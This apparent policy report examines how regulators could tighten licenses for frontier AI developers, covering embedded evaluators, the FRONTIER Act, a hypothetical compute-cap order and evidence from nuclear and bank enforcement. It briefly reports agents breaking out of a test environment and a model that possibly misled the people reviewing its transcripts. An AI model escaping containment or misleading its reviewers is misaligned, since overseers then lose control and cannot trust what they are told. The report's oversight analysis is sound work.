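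METR had less access than it thinks a full investigation needs. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. At OpenAI, the team could not run the main model, which the company had made inaccessible even to its own researchers. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. METR said the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

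### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators access similar to that of its own employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. These "embedded" evaluators would work inside a company for weeks or months, unlike testers who receive a finished model shortly before release.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that the company had started giving outside evaluators employee-like access, beginning with a METR team. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees had desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings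 but can require narrow redactions, which METR can criticize publicly without revealing what they cover.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, is also working with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture would not meet that standard, and under rules like the FCA's, a regulator would at least have to consider whether it was independent enough of Anthropic.

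OpenAI announced four assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misaligned behavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their own safety controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

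Critics say this is much less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI responded that the assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

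Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and their planned work, but concludes that the arrangement does not meet Altman's commitment. That seems right, because an employee who has to go through the company before speaking freely to a tester is unlikely to report an embarrassing fault.

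### The White House Accord and the FRONTIER Act

On September 29, the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump and pledged to use independent outside auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Anthropic and OpenAI now describe their embedded evaluators as part of meeting the accord, so a four-month pilot on terms the company negotiated may count as compliance.

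The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to undergo an annual outside audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks, according to *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. The very largest developers would also have to hire independent verification organizations, which would judge whether a company's framework and other safeguards reduce catastrophic risk enough and could see unredacted records at any time.

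| Arrangement | Legal status | Progress by December 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's Hugging Face investigation | Voluntary | METR published its report on August 26 |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Voluntary | METR has employee-like access; the other partnerships are at an early stage |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Voluntary | OpenAI has signed agreements with four organizations for a first phase |
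| White House Accord | Voluntary | Six companies have signed; Anthropic and OpenAI have named evaluators |
| FRONTIER Act verification | Mandatory if Congress passes the bill | Congress has not passed it |

The developer would choose its own verifier under the bill. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organization that supports the bill, argues in *What They're Saying* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan) that a competitive market of verifiers can adapt faster than fixed rules. But competition could also reward lenient verifiers. The bill's main protections against this are government licensing, a ban on material misrepresentations, and an annual report to Congress on the verifiers' independence. An AI regulator could go further by approving each appointment, as the FCA does.

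### Terms for a testing condition

An order that followed a containment failure could set these terms:

> The licensee must let a team that the regulator appoints examine whether its test environments can contain its agents. The licensee will pay the regulator, and the regulator will pay the team. The team may read unredacted records, run every model involved, and interview any employee in private. Within 60 days, it must report to the regulator and the licensee at the same time. The regulator will publish the report within a further 30 days, leaving out only trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. The licensee must correct each fault by the date the regulator sets, or show that another repair would work as well.

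The last sentence requires the developer to act on the findings. Without it, the developer could admit the testers, accept a critical report and carry on as before. It also lets the developer propose its own repair, since testers who find a weakness may not know the best way to fix it in someone else's system. The regulator should decide disputes over repairs, rather than the testers, because it must defend the order in court.

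### Objections to mandatory testing

There may not be enough qualified testers. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says six people cannot audit a frontier AI company and points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. METR is working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a few organizations are already doing much of this work.

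The shortage of testers is a strong argument against permanent, full audits of every developer, but a weaker one against testing after a breach, because an order can limit the work to one fault. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, which should let it hire. The FRONTIER Act would also let verifiers subcontract specialized work. In the meantime, the regulator should find a team before it sets a deadline, or the developer could be in breach because no tester was free.

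Testers may also go easy on a company that pays them. Routing payment through the regulator removes much of this problem. The Federation of American Scientists wants federally funded research centers to act as assessors. They would also avoid the problem, because they don't rely on developers' money and their agreements with the government restrict outside work.

But testers can depend on a company even if they take no fee. METR acknowledged that during the Hugging Face investigation it was aware that its report might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators in future. It says this affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction, although it stands by its main conclusions. Unlike a change in funding, a legal right of entry would reduce that pressure, because testers would no longer need the company's goodwill to return.

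Developers worry that testers will leak secrets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they got no sensitive information. A license condition could require testers to work on the developer's premises and computers, as METR does at Anthropic, and keep the most sensitive evidence there. The regulator could inspect that evidence and settle any dispute over redactions, so that the company would not decide alone what the public learns.

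The hardest objection to answer is that a clean report may give false assurance. Capability tests can miss what a model can do, and testers may examine a model at the wrong stage of development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Even METR's close examination relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, because there were far too many for three people to read. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled the reviewers.

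Testers should have to list what they could not check and how their tools might have failed. The regulator could then treat a report that finds no problems as one piece of evidence, and repeat the tests when the developer changes its models or safeguards. The NRC did something similar at Davis-Besse, where it required yearly outside assessments after the reactor restarted.

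## Writing, monitoring and lifting the order

A regulator that tightens a license has to state what went wrong, choose terms that fit the fault, check that the company obeys them, and decide when they end. The order below shows how those choices fit together. The order, developer, regulator and licensing law are all hypothetical.

### A hypothetical order

> The license requires the developer to test any model trained with more than 5 × 10²⁵ operations for dangerous capabilities, and to report the results within 14 days of completing the run. The developer completed a run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations on March 1, 2031. It has filed no report, and its staff told inspectors on April 2 that nobody had done the tests. The largest model it has fully tested used 1 × 10²⁶ operations. The regulator therefore does not know whether the new model could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack or make a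 biological weapon, and cannot judge the risk of a larger one. The following terms apply from April 10. (1) The developer must not train any model beyond 1 × 10²⁶ operations, and may use the untested model only for testing and safety repairs. (2) An outside team approved by the regulator must test the finished model by May 25. It must also test each new model at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the cap, and confirm the operations used. (3) A named executive must report the size of every training run and the progress of repairs by the fifth of each month. (4) The regulator will lift these terms once the outside team has reported on the finished model and the developer has shown inspectors twice that its software will not start a large run while a test report is overdue. The regulator will decide within 14 days of an application. (5) The order expires on October 10, 2031. The regulator may renew it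 only on new findings, using evidence from the previous 30 days. (6) If the developer exceeds the cap, it must stop all training until inspectors have checked its count, and it may not use or release the resulting model. The regulator may also fine it up to $1 million a day. A knowingly false report will start proceedings to revoke the license.

The findings rest on facts that the developer has admitted. They don't address whether it skipped the tests on purpose, because the regulator can act to reduce a risk without proving intent. The run was also clearly large enough to require a report. If the true figure were 30% lower, it would still be nearly three times the reporting threshold.

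The regulator bases the order on the risk of not knowing whether the model is dangerous. The order does not state that the model is dangerous, which the regulator could not show without the missing tests.

The cap matches the largest model the developer has fully tested, much as the NRC returned Maine Yankee to a power level that earlier calculations supported. But a cap on training doesn't affect a model that already exists, so the order also limits that model's use.

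Outside testers do the testing because the developer failed to do its own. A run on the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would reach the cap in about 29 days, with a checkpoint roughly every week. A monthly report could easily arrive after a breach, so the regulator uses the checkpoints to enforce the cap and the reports mainly to see whether repairs are on schedule. One executive signs the reports because Starling's managers could not agree on who was responsible for its restriction.

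Both exit criteria are events that the developer and the regulator can observe. The developer doesn't have to prove that its model is safe, which current tests cannot establish. If the tests reveal a dangerous ability, the regulator can issue a new order based on that finding within the 14 days it has to decide on an application. Six months should be enough time for the tests and the new software, and better training methods should not make the cap much less restrictive in that time.

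### Fitting the terms to the breach

The same license could produce very different orders:

| What the developer did | Cap | Outside testing | Reporting | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filed a complete report three weeks late | None | None | Monthly confirmation that it has met its deadlines | Three months |
| Did no tests and filed no report | 10²⁶ operations | The finished model, and new models at four checkpoints | Monthly | Up to six months |
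| Reported tests that nobody had done | The size of the largest model that outsiders have tested | The same, plus repeats of some earlier tests | Monthly, with original records | Six months for the cap, two years for checks on reports |
| Lost control of a model | No agents with access to outside systems | Attempts to break containment before each restart | Weekly, and within 24 hours of a new incident | 90 days, renewable |

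A late report does little harm if the tests took place on time and the results are reassuring. The NRC may give a late report a lower severity level than a missing one. For a first offense, a warning or a small fine might be enough, without any new license condition. A compute cap would be disproportionate, because the report would already have resolved the uncertainty that justified the cap. Repeated lateness is more serious, and the NRC treats even a minor violation as more than minor if the company willfully leaves it uncorrected.

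What the developer knew matters when a report is missing. The NRC does not normally cite a company for failing to report something it didn't know about, but it normally does if the company knew the facts and didn't realize it had to report them. By that standard, a developer that knew the size of its training run but misread its license would still be in breach.

If the developer invented its latest results, the regulator can no longer trust the earlier report that made a cap of 10²⁶ operations seem reasonable. The regulator should lower the cap to the number of operations used for the largest model that outsiders have tested, then raise it again if repeat tests support that report's results.

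The terms should also depend on who made the false statement and why. The FCA considers whether a firm seems to have misled it knowingly or by accident, and the NRC looks at the person's seniority and any advantage gained. An engineer who copied figures from the wrong file creates a smaller problem than an executive who signed a report on tests that never happened to keep a launch on schedule. Outside checks are a sensible response to the second case. After a case involving falsified rifle inspection records, Holtec agreed to have external experts assess security at Oyster Creek and its other closed nuclear plants, according to TMIA, a campaign group.

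A regulator should not settle for a voluntary commitment from a company that has lied to it. The *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Enforcement Manual* (2024) tells staff to issue an order instead of a confirmatory action letter when a case raises doubts about integrity or when the company might not keep its promises.

When a developer loses control of a model, the regulator should immediately stop the activity that failed, not just tighten the current terms. If existing agents have broken out of a test environment, that means barring the developer from running agents with access to outside systems. A cap on training compute would do little, since smaller models might be able to break out too. The regulator could let other training continue unless the same weakness affected it. It should also consider the developer's own response, as the FCA does when it restricts a firm. A developer that caught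 the incident within an hour and reported it that day has given the regulator some reason to trust its monitoring, unlike one that heard about it from the victim.

### Checking that the company has complied

NRC inspectors follow up on every order. Under the NRC's *Follow-up on Traditional Enforcement Actions* (2026), they usually do this after the company reports that it has finished, but they can check recurring duties sooner. They must determine whether the company met the order's terms and whether its repairs solved the problem, and promptly tell the Office of Enforcement if the company has not complied.

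The NRC warns inspectors to look closely at repairs that consist only of new procedures or training, because companies sometimes overuse them. In the hypothetical case, the developer might email its staff a reminder to file test reports. A reminder takes little effort to send and is easy to forget, so the exit criteria require software that blocks the next run.

The NRC plans on up to 32 hours of direct inspection for this procedure. That may be enough to confirm that a plant has installed a pump, but an AI regulator could not supervise months of training in that time. The outside team would have to do most of the continuous supervision, and the regulator's inspectors would check a sample of its results.

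Action letters get a lighter check. The NRC decides case by case whether to inspect before closing one. Every office that helped write the letter must agree that the company has done enough before the office that issued it closes it in writing. NRC staff can let a plant restart on spoken notice before the paperwork arrives. The company must tell the NRC when it has finished or if it cannot meet the schedule. This duty is legally binding, unlike the company's other promises in the letter.

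Regulators can lose track of old orders unless someone is responsible for closing them. In 2012, the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Use of Orders* recommended that the agency define what follow-up, tracking and closure it expected for each type of order. The auditors found no missed follow-up in the orders they reviewed, so the recommendation was a precaution. A new AI regulator could avoid the problem by keeping a public list of its orders, with the responsible official and next review date for each.

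### Relaxing, withdrawing or rescinding a term

An NRC order usually becomes part of the license and can last as long as the license does. The NRC can ease an order in three ways, either at the company's request or on its own initiative. It *relaxes* a term by enforcing it less strictly, for example by extending a deadline. It *withdraws* a term by choosing not to enforce it. It *rescinds* a term when it discovers that it based the term on a mistake of fact or law.

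The AI regulator could relax its order by postponing the May 25 deadline if no qualified testers were available. It could drop the monthly reporting requirement if a new regulation required every developer to file the same reports. If a recount showed that the run had used only 4 × 10²⁵ operations, the developer would never have owed a test report, so the regulator should rescind the whole order.

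The manual gives staff five things to consider when a company claims "good cause" for relief: whether safety would remain acceptable, whether the company has made reasonable efforts and just needs more time, whether a new rule now covers the issue, whether the term still serves its purpose, and whether circumstances have changed. The list is not exhaustive, so a company cannot be sure that any particular achievement will be enough.

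A company may also ask the NRC to drop a binding term because it has introduced some other protection. The company could later abandon that protection, so the manual requires staff to consider writing it into a revised order. If an AI developer offered continuous monitoring in exchange for a higher cap, the regulator should make the monitoring binding before raising the cap.

### Four ways to end a restriction

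*Automatic expiry* protects a company from a regulator that forgets about an order or delays a decision, but it also lets the developer wait instead of fixing the problem. A cap that expired in October would barely affect a developer that had not planned another large run until November, and the developer might make no repairs. The hypothetical order reduces this risk by stopping the developer from using its new model until the restriction ends, but a company willing to delay its release could still wait for the order to expire. The underlying duty to test should therefore remain in the license after that.

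*Renewal on fresh findings* lets a regulator keep a restriction that is still needed. The FRONTIER Act would provide for such renewals every 90 days. Officials may treat renewal as a formality and copy the last set of findings, which is why the hypothetical order requires recent evidence. They may also look for unrelated faults to justify an extension, so a renewal should address only the original problem, with a separate order for any new one. An understaffed regulator could miss the deadline and let a necessary restriction lapse.

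*Release in stages* tests the repair while some protection remains. After a satisfactory report on the finished model, the regulator could raise the cap from 1 × 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁶ operations, then remove it once a training run under the higher cap had passed every checkpoint. For a developer that lost control of its agents, the first stage might allow them to work only on isolated computers, and the next might give them access to a few approved websites. But the regulator learns little from a stage if the developer barely uses what it newly allows, and some faults may appear only at full scale. Each stage also gives officials another chance to delay, so the order should set a decision date for each.

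*Release on application* makes the company gather the evidence, which it can usually do more easily than the regulator. The FCA may ask the firm's board to confirm that this evidence is complete and accurate. An independent review can also help the regulator decide whether to lift the order. FNZ's *Statement on the conclusion of the Section 166 review and VREQ* announced that the FCA had lifted a voluntary requirement on FNZ's UK business after a skilled person review that finished in April 2025. The statement credits large investments in governance and risk management, though it is the company's own account.

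The weakness of relying on applications is that a restriction can continue because nobody applies, or because officials do not act when somebody does.

### A condition that outlasted its reason

Both things happened to a British claims management company, which helps customers seek compensation. The Complaints Commissioner (2024), who reviews complaints about UK financial regulators, traced what went wrong.

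In November 2021, the firm accepted a voluntary requirement over claims on its websites, including "no win no fee" labels. The terms would apply until the FCA was satisfied that it could lift them. On February 24, 2022, the FCA told the firm that it had closed its file and needed no further correspondence. The firm reasonably thought the matter was over, but the requirement stayed on the public register.

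In April, the FCA emailed the firm to explain how to apply for removal, but the email went into a spam folder. In June, officials raised unrelated concerns about the firm's websites and linked them to the "current" requirement. The firm found the email in April 2023 and applied at once. As late as February 2024, FCA staff were telling the firm that the requirement would stay until it had dealt with the website concerns.

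The FCA removed the requirement on May 16, 2024, almost 27 months after closing its file and 13 months after the firm applied. The FCA is supposed to decide even incomplete applications within 12 months.

When the Complaints Commissioner pressed it, the FCA conceded that it could have lifted the requirement without an application, and that it could not use a satisfied requirement to deal with new issues. It later apologized for its errors. The Commissioner rejected the firm's claim that officials were retaliating against it for complaining. Confusion is the more likely explanation, since the FCA's teams either did not know about its internal guides to the process or did not follow them.

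An AI regulator could make the same mistake without bad intent, and a developer would lose far more from 27 months under a compute cap. The person who confirms that a company has met the exit criteria should therefore have to lift the restriction at the same time, or give written reasons for keeping it.

Clear criteria would also have helped. A company can't tell from "until we are satisfied" what it must do, and "until the model is safe" would be no clearer. But if the criteria are very precise, a company may meet them exactly and leave the real fault in place. The hypothetical developer, for example, could install its blocking software and then label a large run as several small ones. Inspectors should therefore try to get around a repair before they accept it.

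### Breaking the tightened terms

A company that breaks a tightened condition has failed twice, so the regulator has good reason to respond more severely the second time. The NRC can revoke a license if the holder is unable or unwilling to comply, or refuses to correct a violation. The FCA can cancel a firm's permission for repeatedly failing to comply with requirements, or for breaking the material terms of a formal settlement without a reasonable excuse.

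The regulator's response should still be proportionate to the violation. The NRC does not ordinarily suspend an activity over a failure that was not willful and that the company has adequately corrected. If the hypothetical developer exceeded its cap by 2% because of a counting error, then stopped and reported it, a check of its records and perhaps a small fine would be enough. If it deliberately trained to twice the cap, the regulator should consider suspending its license.

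Fines alone might not deter that second kind of breach. Going from 1 × 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁶ operations would take the example cluster another 29 days, so at $1 million a day the maximum fine would be $29 million. A developer could well decide that a leading model is worth more than that. The ban on using or releasing the resulting model is a stronger deterrent because it removes the reason for breaking the cap.

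The order should set out these consequences from the start. The NRC requires an order's cover letter to warn that a breach may bring civil and criminal sanctions. A more specific warning is better because executives can weigh the consequences before they approve a run, and a cloud provider can see why it should refuse to supply the extra computing. Specific warnings also make it harder for officials to back down quietly when a powerful company tests them.

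A regulator that promised to revoke the license for any breach would probably never do it, and its inspectors might hesitate to record small violations. Under the hypothetical order, a breach instead halts training automatically, since even an honest mistake requires a recount, and the regulator sets the fine once it knows what happened.

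## Whether tightened conditions change behaviour

A regulator tightens a license partly to fix a fault and partly to give the company and its competitors a reason to avoid future faults. The evidence on whether this works comes from other industries, mainly pollution control, banking and nuclear power. It gives some support to escalating penalties but also shows that a company can comply on paper without becoming much safer.

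### Why a milder sanction can deter more

Ayres and Braithwaite use broadcasting to illustrate the weakness of drastic sanctions. Officials can take a television station off the air only for extraordinary offenses, and the station's owners know this. Similarly, if a crime carries the death penalty, jurors who think that excessive will not convict, so a very harsh law can end up weakly enforced.

Their solution is to give the regulator a range of sanctions and have it play "tit for tat". The regulator cooperates at first, punishes a company that cheats, and eases off once the company complies again. The idea comes partly from game theory and partly from Braithwaite's fieldwork among drug companies, coal mines and nursing homes. He found that some executives obeyed the law only when it was profitable, while many others obeyed because it was the law and resented regulators who treated them as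 cheats. A license condition suits this approach because the regulator can remove it when the company has fixed the problem.

Large powers may also work even if regulators rarely use them. A study of 96 Australian regulators identified a group of "benign big guns", which had enormous powers, such as closing an insurer or stopping production on an oil rig, but hardly ever used them. Companies may have complied because they feared those powers, but an agency afraid to confront its industry would also have rarely used them.

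This approach assumes that early breaches do limited harm, and a single catastrophic breach would leave no room for gradual steps.

### A simple deterrence calculation

The argument for a middle step can be written as a product:

expected loss = chance of detection × chance the regulator uses the sanction × loss to the company

Suppose, for illustration, that the regulator detects half of all breaches. Revocation would cost the developer $10 billion, but the regulator revokes the license for only 2% of detected breaches. A restriction would cost $1 billion, and the regulator imposes one for 60% of detected breaches.

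Revocation: 0.5 × 0.02 × $10 billion = $100 million

Restriction: 0.5 × 0.60 × $1 billion = $300 million

The restriction costs the developer a tenth as much as revocation but deters three times as strongly, because the regulator uses it 30 times as often. Better detection would not change that ratio, but it could make the restriction a strong enough deterrent. If skipping safety tests were worth $400 million to the developer, neither sanction would deter it at the current chance of detection. If that chance rose to 80%, the expected loss from the restriction would rise to $480 million, which would be enough to deter the developer.

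The result depends heavily on the 60% figure. The restriction is the stronger deterrent only if the regulator uses it in more than 20% of detected cases. About 4% of the NRC's escalated actions in 2024 were confirmatory orders. At that rate, the expected loss from the restriction would be $20 million. Many of those cases probably did not call for an order, so 4% is too low an estimate for the worst breaches, but Congress can't ensure that officials will use a power just by creating it.

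The NRC has faced this criticism before. According to the summary of a 1987 report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, NRC inspectors had found more than 12,000 safety violations over six years. The Los Angeles Times' *Clear Rules for Closing Nuclear Plants Urged* reported GAO's finding that the NRC let violations continue for so long that accidents sometimes forced companies to shut plants themselves. GAO wanted the NRC to tell companies which problems could lead to a shutdown. An AI regulator could likewise tell developers which problems could lead to tighter license conditions, which would make its threats more credible before it had carried any out.

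The formula also leaves out several things that matter:

- It treats a breach as a deliberate choice. Starling, Monzo and CB Payments broke their customer limits largely through poor controls, and a bigger threat does not by itself fix faulty software.
- It treats the company as one person. An executive whose bonus depends on a launch may not suffer much from a restriction that arrives two years later.
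- It holds detection constant, although a harsher sanction gives staff more reason to hide a breach.
- It ignores the protection that a restriction provides directly. A cap on training reduces the danger from one developer even if it deters nobody else.

### Evidence that escalation works

Earnhart and Glicksman (2015) noted that few studies had compared coercive and cooperative enforcement. The best evidence on escalation comes from air pollution regulation. The US Environmental Protection Agency classes some plants as "high priority violators", which then face more inspections and higher fines until they fix their problems. One Texas oil refinery got this status in 2011 after a leak. It was fined double the usual amount for its next minor release, and it left the status in 2013 after making two investments in pollution controls.

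Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated how much this system achieves. They used more than 2.3 million quarterly observations of industrial plants over seven years to estimate what fines, inspections and new equipment cost the plants, then simulated a system without escalation. If total fines stayed the same, pollution damage would rise by 164%. To keep damage at its actual level, the EPA would have to collect 519% more in fines.

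An earlier version of the study estimated that the status alone was as costly to a plant as a fine of $10,900 per quarter, possibly because it hurt the plant's reputation. Making the fines escalate more steeply would have had little further effect. These are simulations, so they depend on the study's model of how plants make decisions. The status brings extra scrutiny and fines but does not limit what a plant can produce. Still, the study tests Ayres and Braithwaite's central claim more directly than most, and the estimated effect is large.

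Sanctions milder than fines may do much less to change behaviour. Shimshack and Ward (2002) found that fines significantly reduced water pollution violations, both at the fined firm and at others under the same regulator. Enforcement actions less severe than fines had a substantially smaller effect. So a sanction between a warning and revocation has to burden the company to work.

The Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shows how little small fines can achieve. According to *NRC's Restart Actions Appear Reasonable But Criteria Needed*, a GAO report, the NRC issued eight notices of violation between 1970 and 1987, and the operator paid $485,000 in penalties. The agency then shut the plant and ordered the operator to reduce its backlog of repairs. The operator found the backlog was larger than it had thought, but had cut it significantly by March 1989. This is only one plant, and it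 improved under a shutdown, which is harsher than a tightened condition.

### What happened to restricted banks

Orders against US banks are a closer match, because they often require a bank to change how it operates while letting it stay open. Delis, Staikouras and Tsoumas's *Formal Enforcement Actions and Bank Behavior* examined enforcement actions over basic financial safety between 2000 and 2010. On average, sanctioned banks reduced both the share of their loans that borrowers had stopped repaying and their risk-weighted assets, a measure that counts risky loans more heavily than safe ones. But they did not increase their regulatory capital, which absorbs losses. The effects were weaker after the financial crisis.

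A 2013 version of the paper reported less favourable results. It found that these sanctions reduced risk-weighted assets but increased the risk of insolvency, possibly because regulators acted too late. A developer could likewise respond to an order by improving the number its regulator tracks without becoming safer overall.

The orders were costly. *Supervisory enforcement actions and bank deposits* (2019), by the same researchers, found that total deposits at sanctioned banks fell by 8.5% in the following year. Uninsured deposits fell by 14.5%, about twice the fall in insured deposits, which suggests that customers with more to lose were quicker to leave. A published order can therefore cost much more than complying with its terms.

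### The selection problem

Studies like these are hard to interpret because regulators restrict companies that are already in trouble. Delis and colleagues found that regulators were more likely to sanction banks with riskier assets. An NRC study of nuclear plants found that past performance was the most consistent predictor of future performance on most measures.

Suppose a regulator restricts a developer that had eight serious incidents last year, and the developer has five this year while its unrestricted competitors have two each. The restriction looks harmful if the developer is compared with its competitors, and effective if this year is compared with last. The first comparison could mislead because the developer was already worse than its competitors before the restriction, and the second because an unusually bad year is often followed by a better one even if nobody intervenes.

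One way around this is to run randomized trials, which assign companies to treatments by chance. Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque (2017), in *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety*, cite two such trials on pollution. In one, fines made firms more likely to report their own violations, but more frequent audits did not. In the other, removing auditors' conflicts of interest reduced violations and led firms to do more to limit pollution. The second result supports having the regulator, rather than the developer, choose and pay outside testers.

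There are too few frontier developers for an AI regulator to run a meaningful trial, but the regulator could repeat the same test at one company before and after an order. For example, it could plant misbehavior and measure how much of it the company's monitors catch.

### Evidence from nuclear inspections

A further difficulty is that researchers see only the violations that inspectors find or companies report. Feinstein's *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (1989) used data from more than 1,000 NRC inspections to build statistical models that allowed for violations inspectors missed. It also studied how inspectors differed in their ability to detect violations, and whether undetected violations were related to abnormal events at the plants. Bizet and colleagues consider some of Feinstein's statistical assumptions arbitrary, but their findings on compliance agree with his.

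One study examined local commissions in France that question plant managers and inform residents but cannot punish anyone. Their budgets ranged from about €5,000 to more than €190,000 a year. To separate the effect of monitoring from the effect of having a dangerous plant nearby, the researchers used errors in local governments' revenue forecasts, which changed the budgets for reasons unrelated to safety. An extra €2,000 a year improved managers' compliance with incident-reporting rules by about 1%, but did not significantly increase the care they took over safety.

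An AI developer might report more incidents after an order tightens its license because it has become more honest, even if its models behave no worse. A regulator that judged the order by the number of reports would then wrongly conclude that it had failed. Bizet and colleagues avoided this problem partly by looking at automatic reactor shutdowns, which managers cannot hide because they interrupt the electricity supply.

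Financial incentives may do more to improve safety itself. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared US reactors sold to independent power producers with those that stayed with price-regulated utilities, and found that safety improved after the sales. Hausman explains that a plant selling power in a competitive market has good reason to avoid incidents that could cause a costly shutdown. This suggests that the threat of lost business can make a company more careful, although the study did not examine license conditions.

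*Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that reactors whose operating licenses took 1% longer to review had about 0.4% fewer reportable safety events once they were running. This is only a correlation, and it concerns the original license rather than later changes to it.

### Objections to restricting AI developers

A developer could respond to a cap by moving its training abroad or to an affiliate. If the order covers affiliates and bans the sale or use of any model trained in breach, a company whose main customers are in the regulator's country would gain little by moving. Moving a very large data center to avoid a six-month order also makes little sense, though it might to avoid a permanent one. But none of this would restrain a foreign developer that had never needed a license.

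Competitors may gain while one developer is held back, and if those competitors are equally careless, the public will be no safer. The regulator cannot entirely prevent them from gaining, because the restriction deters largely through lost business. But it can check whether other developers have the same fault and impose the same terms on those that do. It should also be more lenient with a company that reported its own fault, or others will learn not to report theirs.

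Enforcement can also harm a firm's customers. Danisewicz, McGowan and colleagues (2014), in *The real effects of regulatory enforcement actions*, found that severe orders against banks that operated in a single local market temporarily slowed income growth and raised unemployment in the surrounding county, because the banks cut their lending. Most AI customers could probably switch suppliers more easily than a small-town business could find another bank, but a regulator should still hesitate before withdrawing a model that hospitals or power companies depend on.

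Regulators also know much less than the companies they supervise. NRC managers once estimated that their inspectors saw about 5% of a nuclear plant's activities, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. GAO later urged the NRC to find out why its regional offices differed in how they identified and resolved problems. The gap in knowledge is likely to be wider in AI, where the technology changes faster. But companies can also be wrong. *Book Review*, a LessWrong post about the nuclear history *Safe Enough?*, describes how early regulators and the nuclear industry both misunderstood the risks.

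One response is to start strictly and relax later. *Responsive regulation (3)* (2020) describes regulators who did this with new energy efficiency requirements, becoming more flexible once they knew how firms behaved and planned to comply. An AI regulator could similarly impose a tight cap for a few weeks and loosen it as outside testers reported their results. Careful developers would be restricted until the regulator learned that they were careful, so this makes sense only where the possible harm is severe.

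A well-resourced company may negotiate weaker terms. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by a watchdog group, complained that the NRC let companies propose their own alternatives to its requests. It also cited a 1993 inspector general's report in which inspectors said they had been discouraged from finding violations. POGO was campaigning for tougher regulation, but its complaint fits Ayres and Braithwaite's theory. They accept that a company can gain by holding out, since negotiation postpones its costs and may win concessions, and they propose increasing penalties and inspections while it delays. An AI regulator could publish default terms that take effect on a fixed date unless the two sides agree on something at least as protective.

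Officials could also tighten conditions to reward friends or punish critics, as some observers suspected of the June 2026 directive against Anthropic. This may be the most serious objection, because officials can restrict a license without the huge public fight that revocation would bring. That makes restriction a better deterrent than revocation, but also easier to abuse. Written findings and quick access to a court provide some protection against retaliation.

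Favoritism is harder to prevent. Wolak and Taylor describe regulatory capture, in which companies get lax supervision or protection from competition, and officials may get political contributions or lucrative jobs later. A favored developer will not sue over terms that are too lenient, and under rules like the NRC's, outsiders cannot use a hearing to ask for stricter ones. A licensing law could require the regulator to publish its reasons whenever it decides not to tighten a license after inspectors confirm a serious breach. Competitors and journalists could then compare how the regulator had treated different companies.
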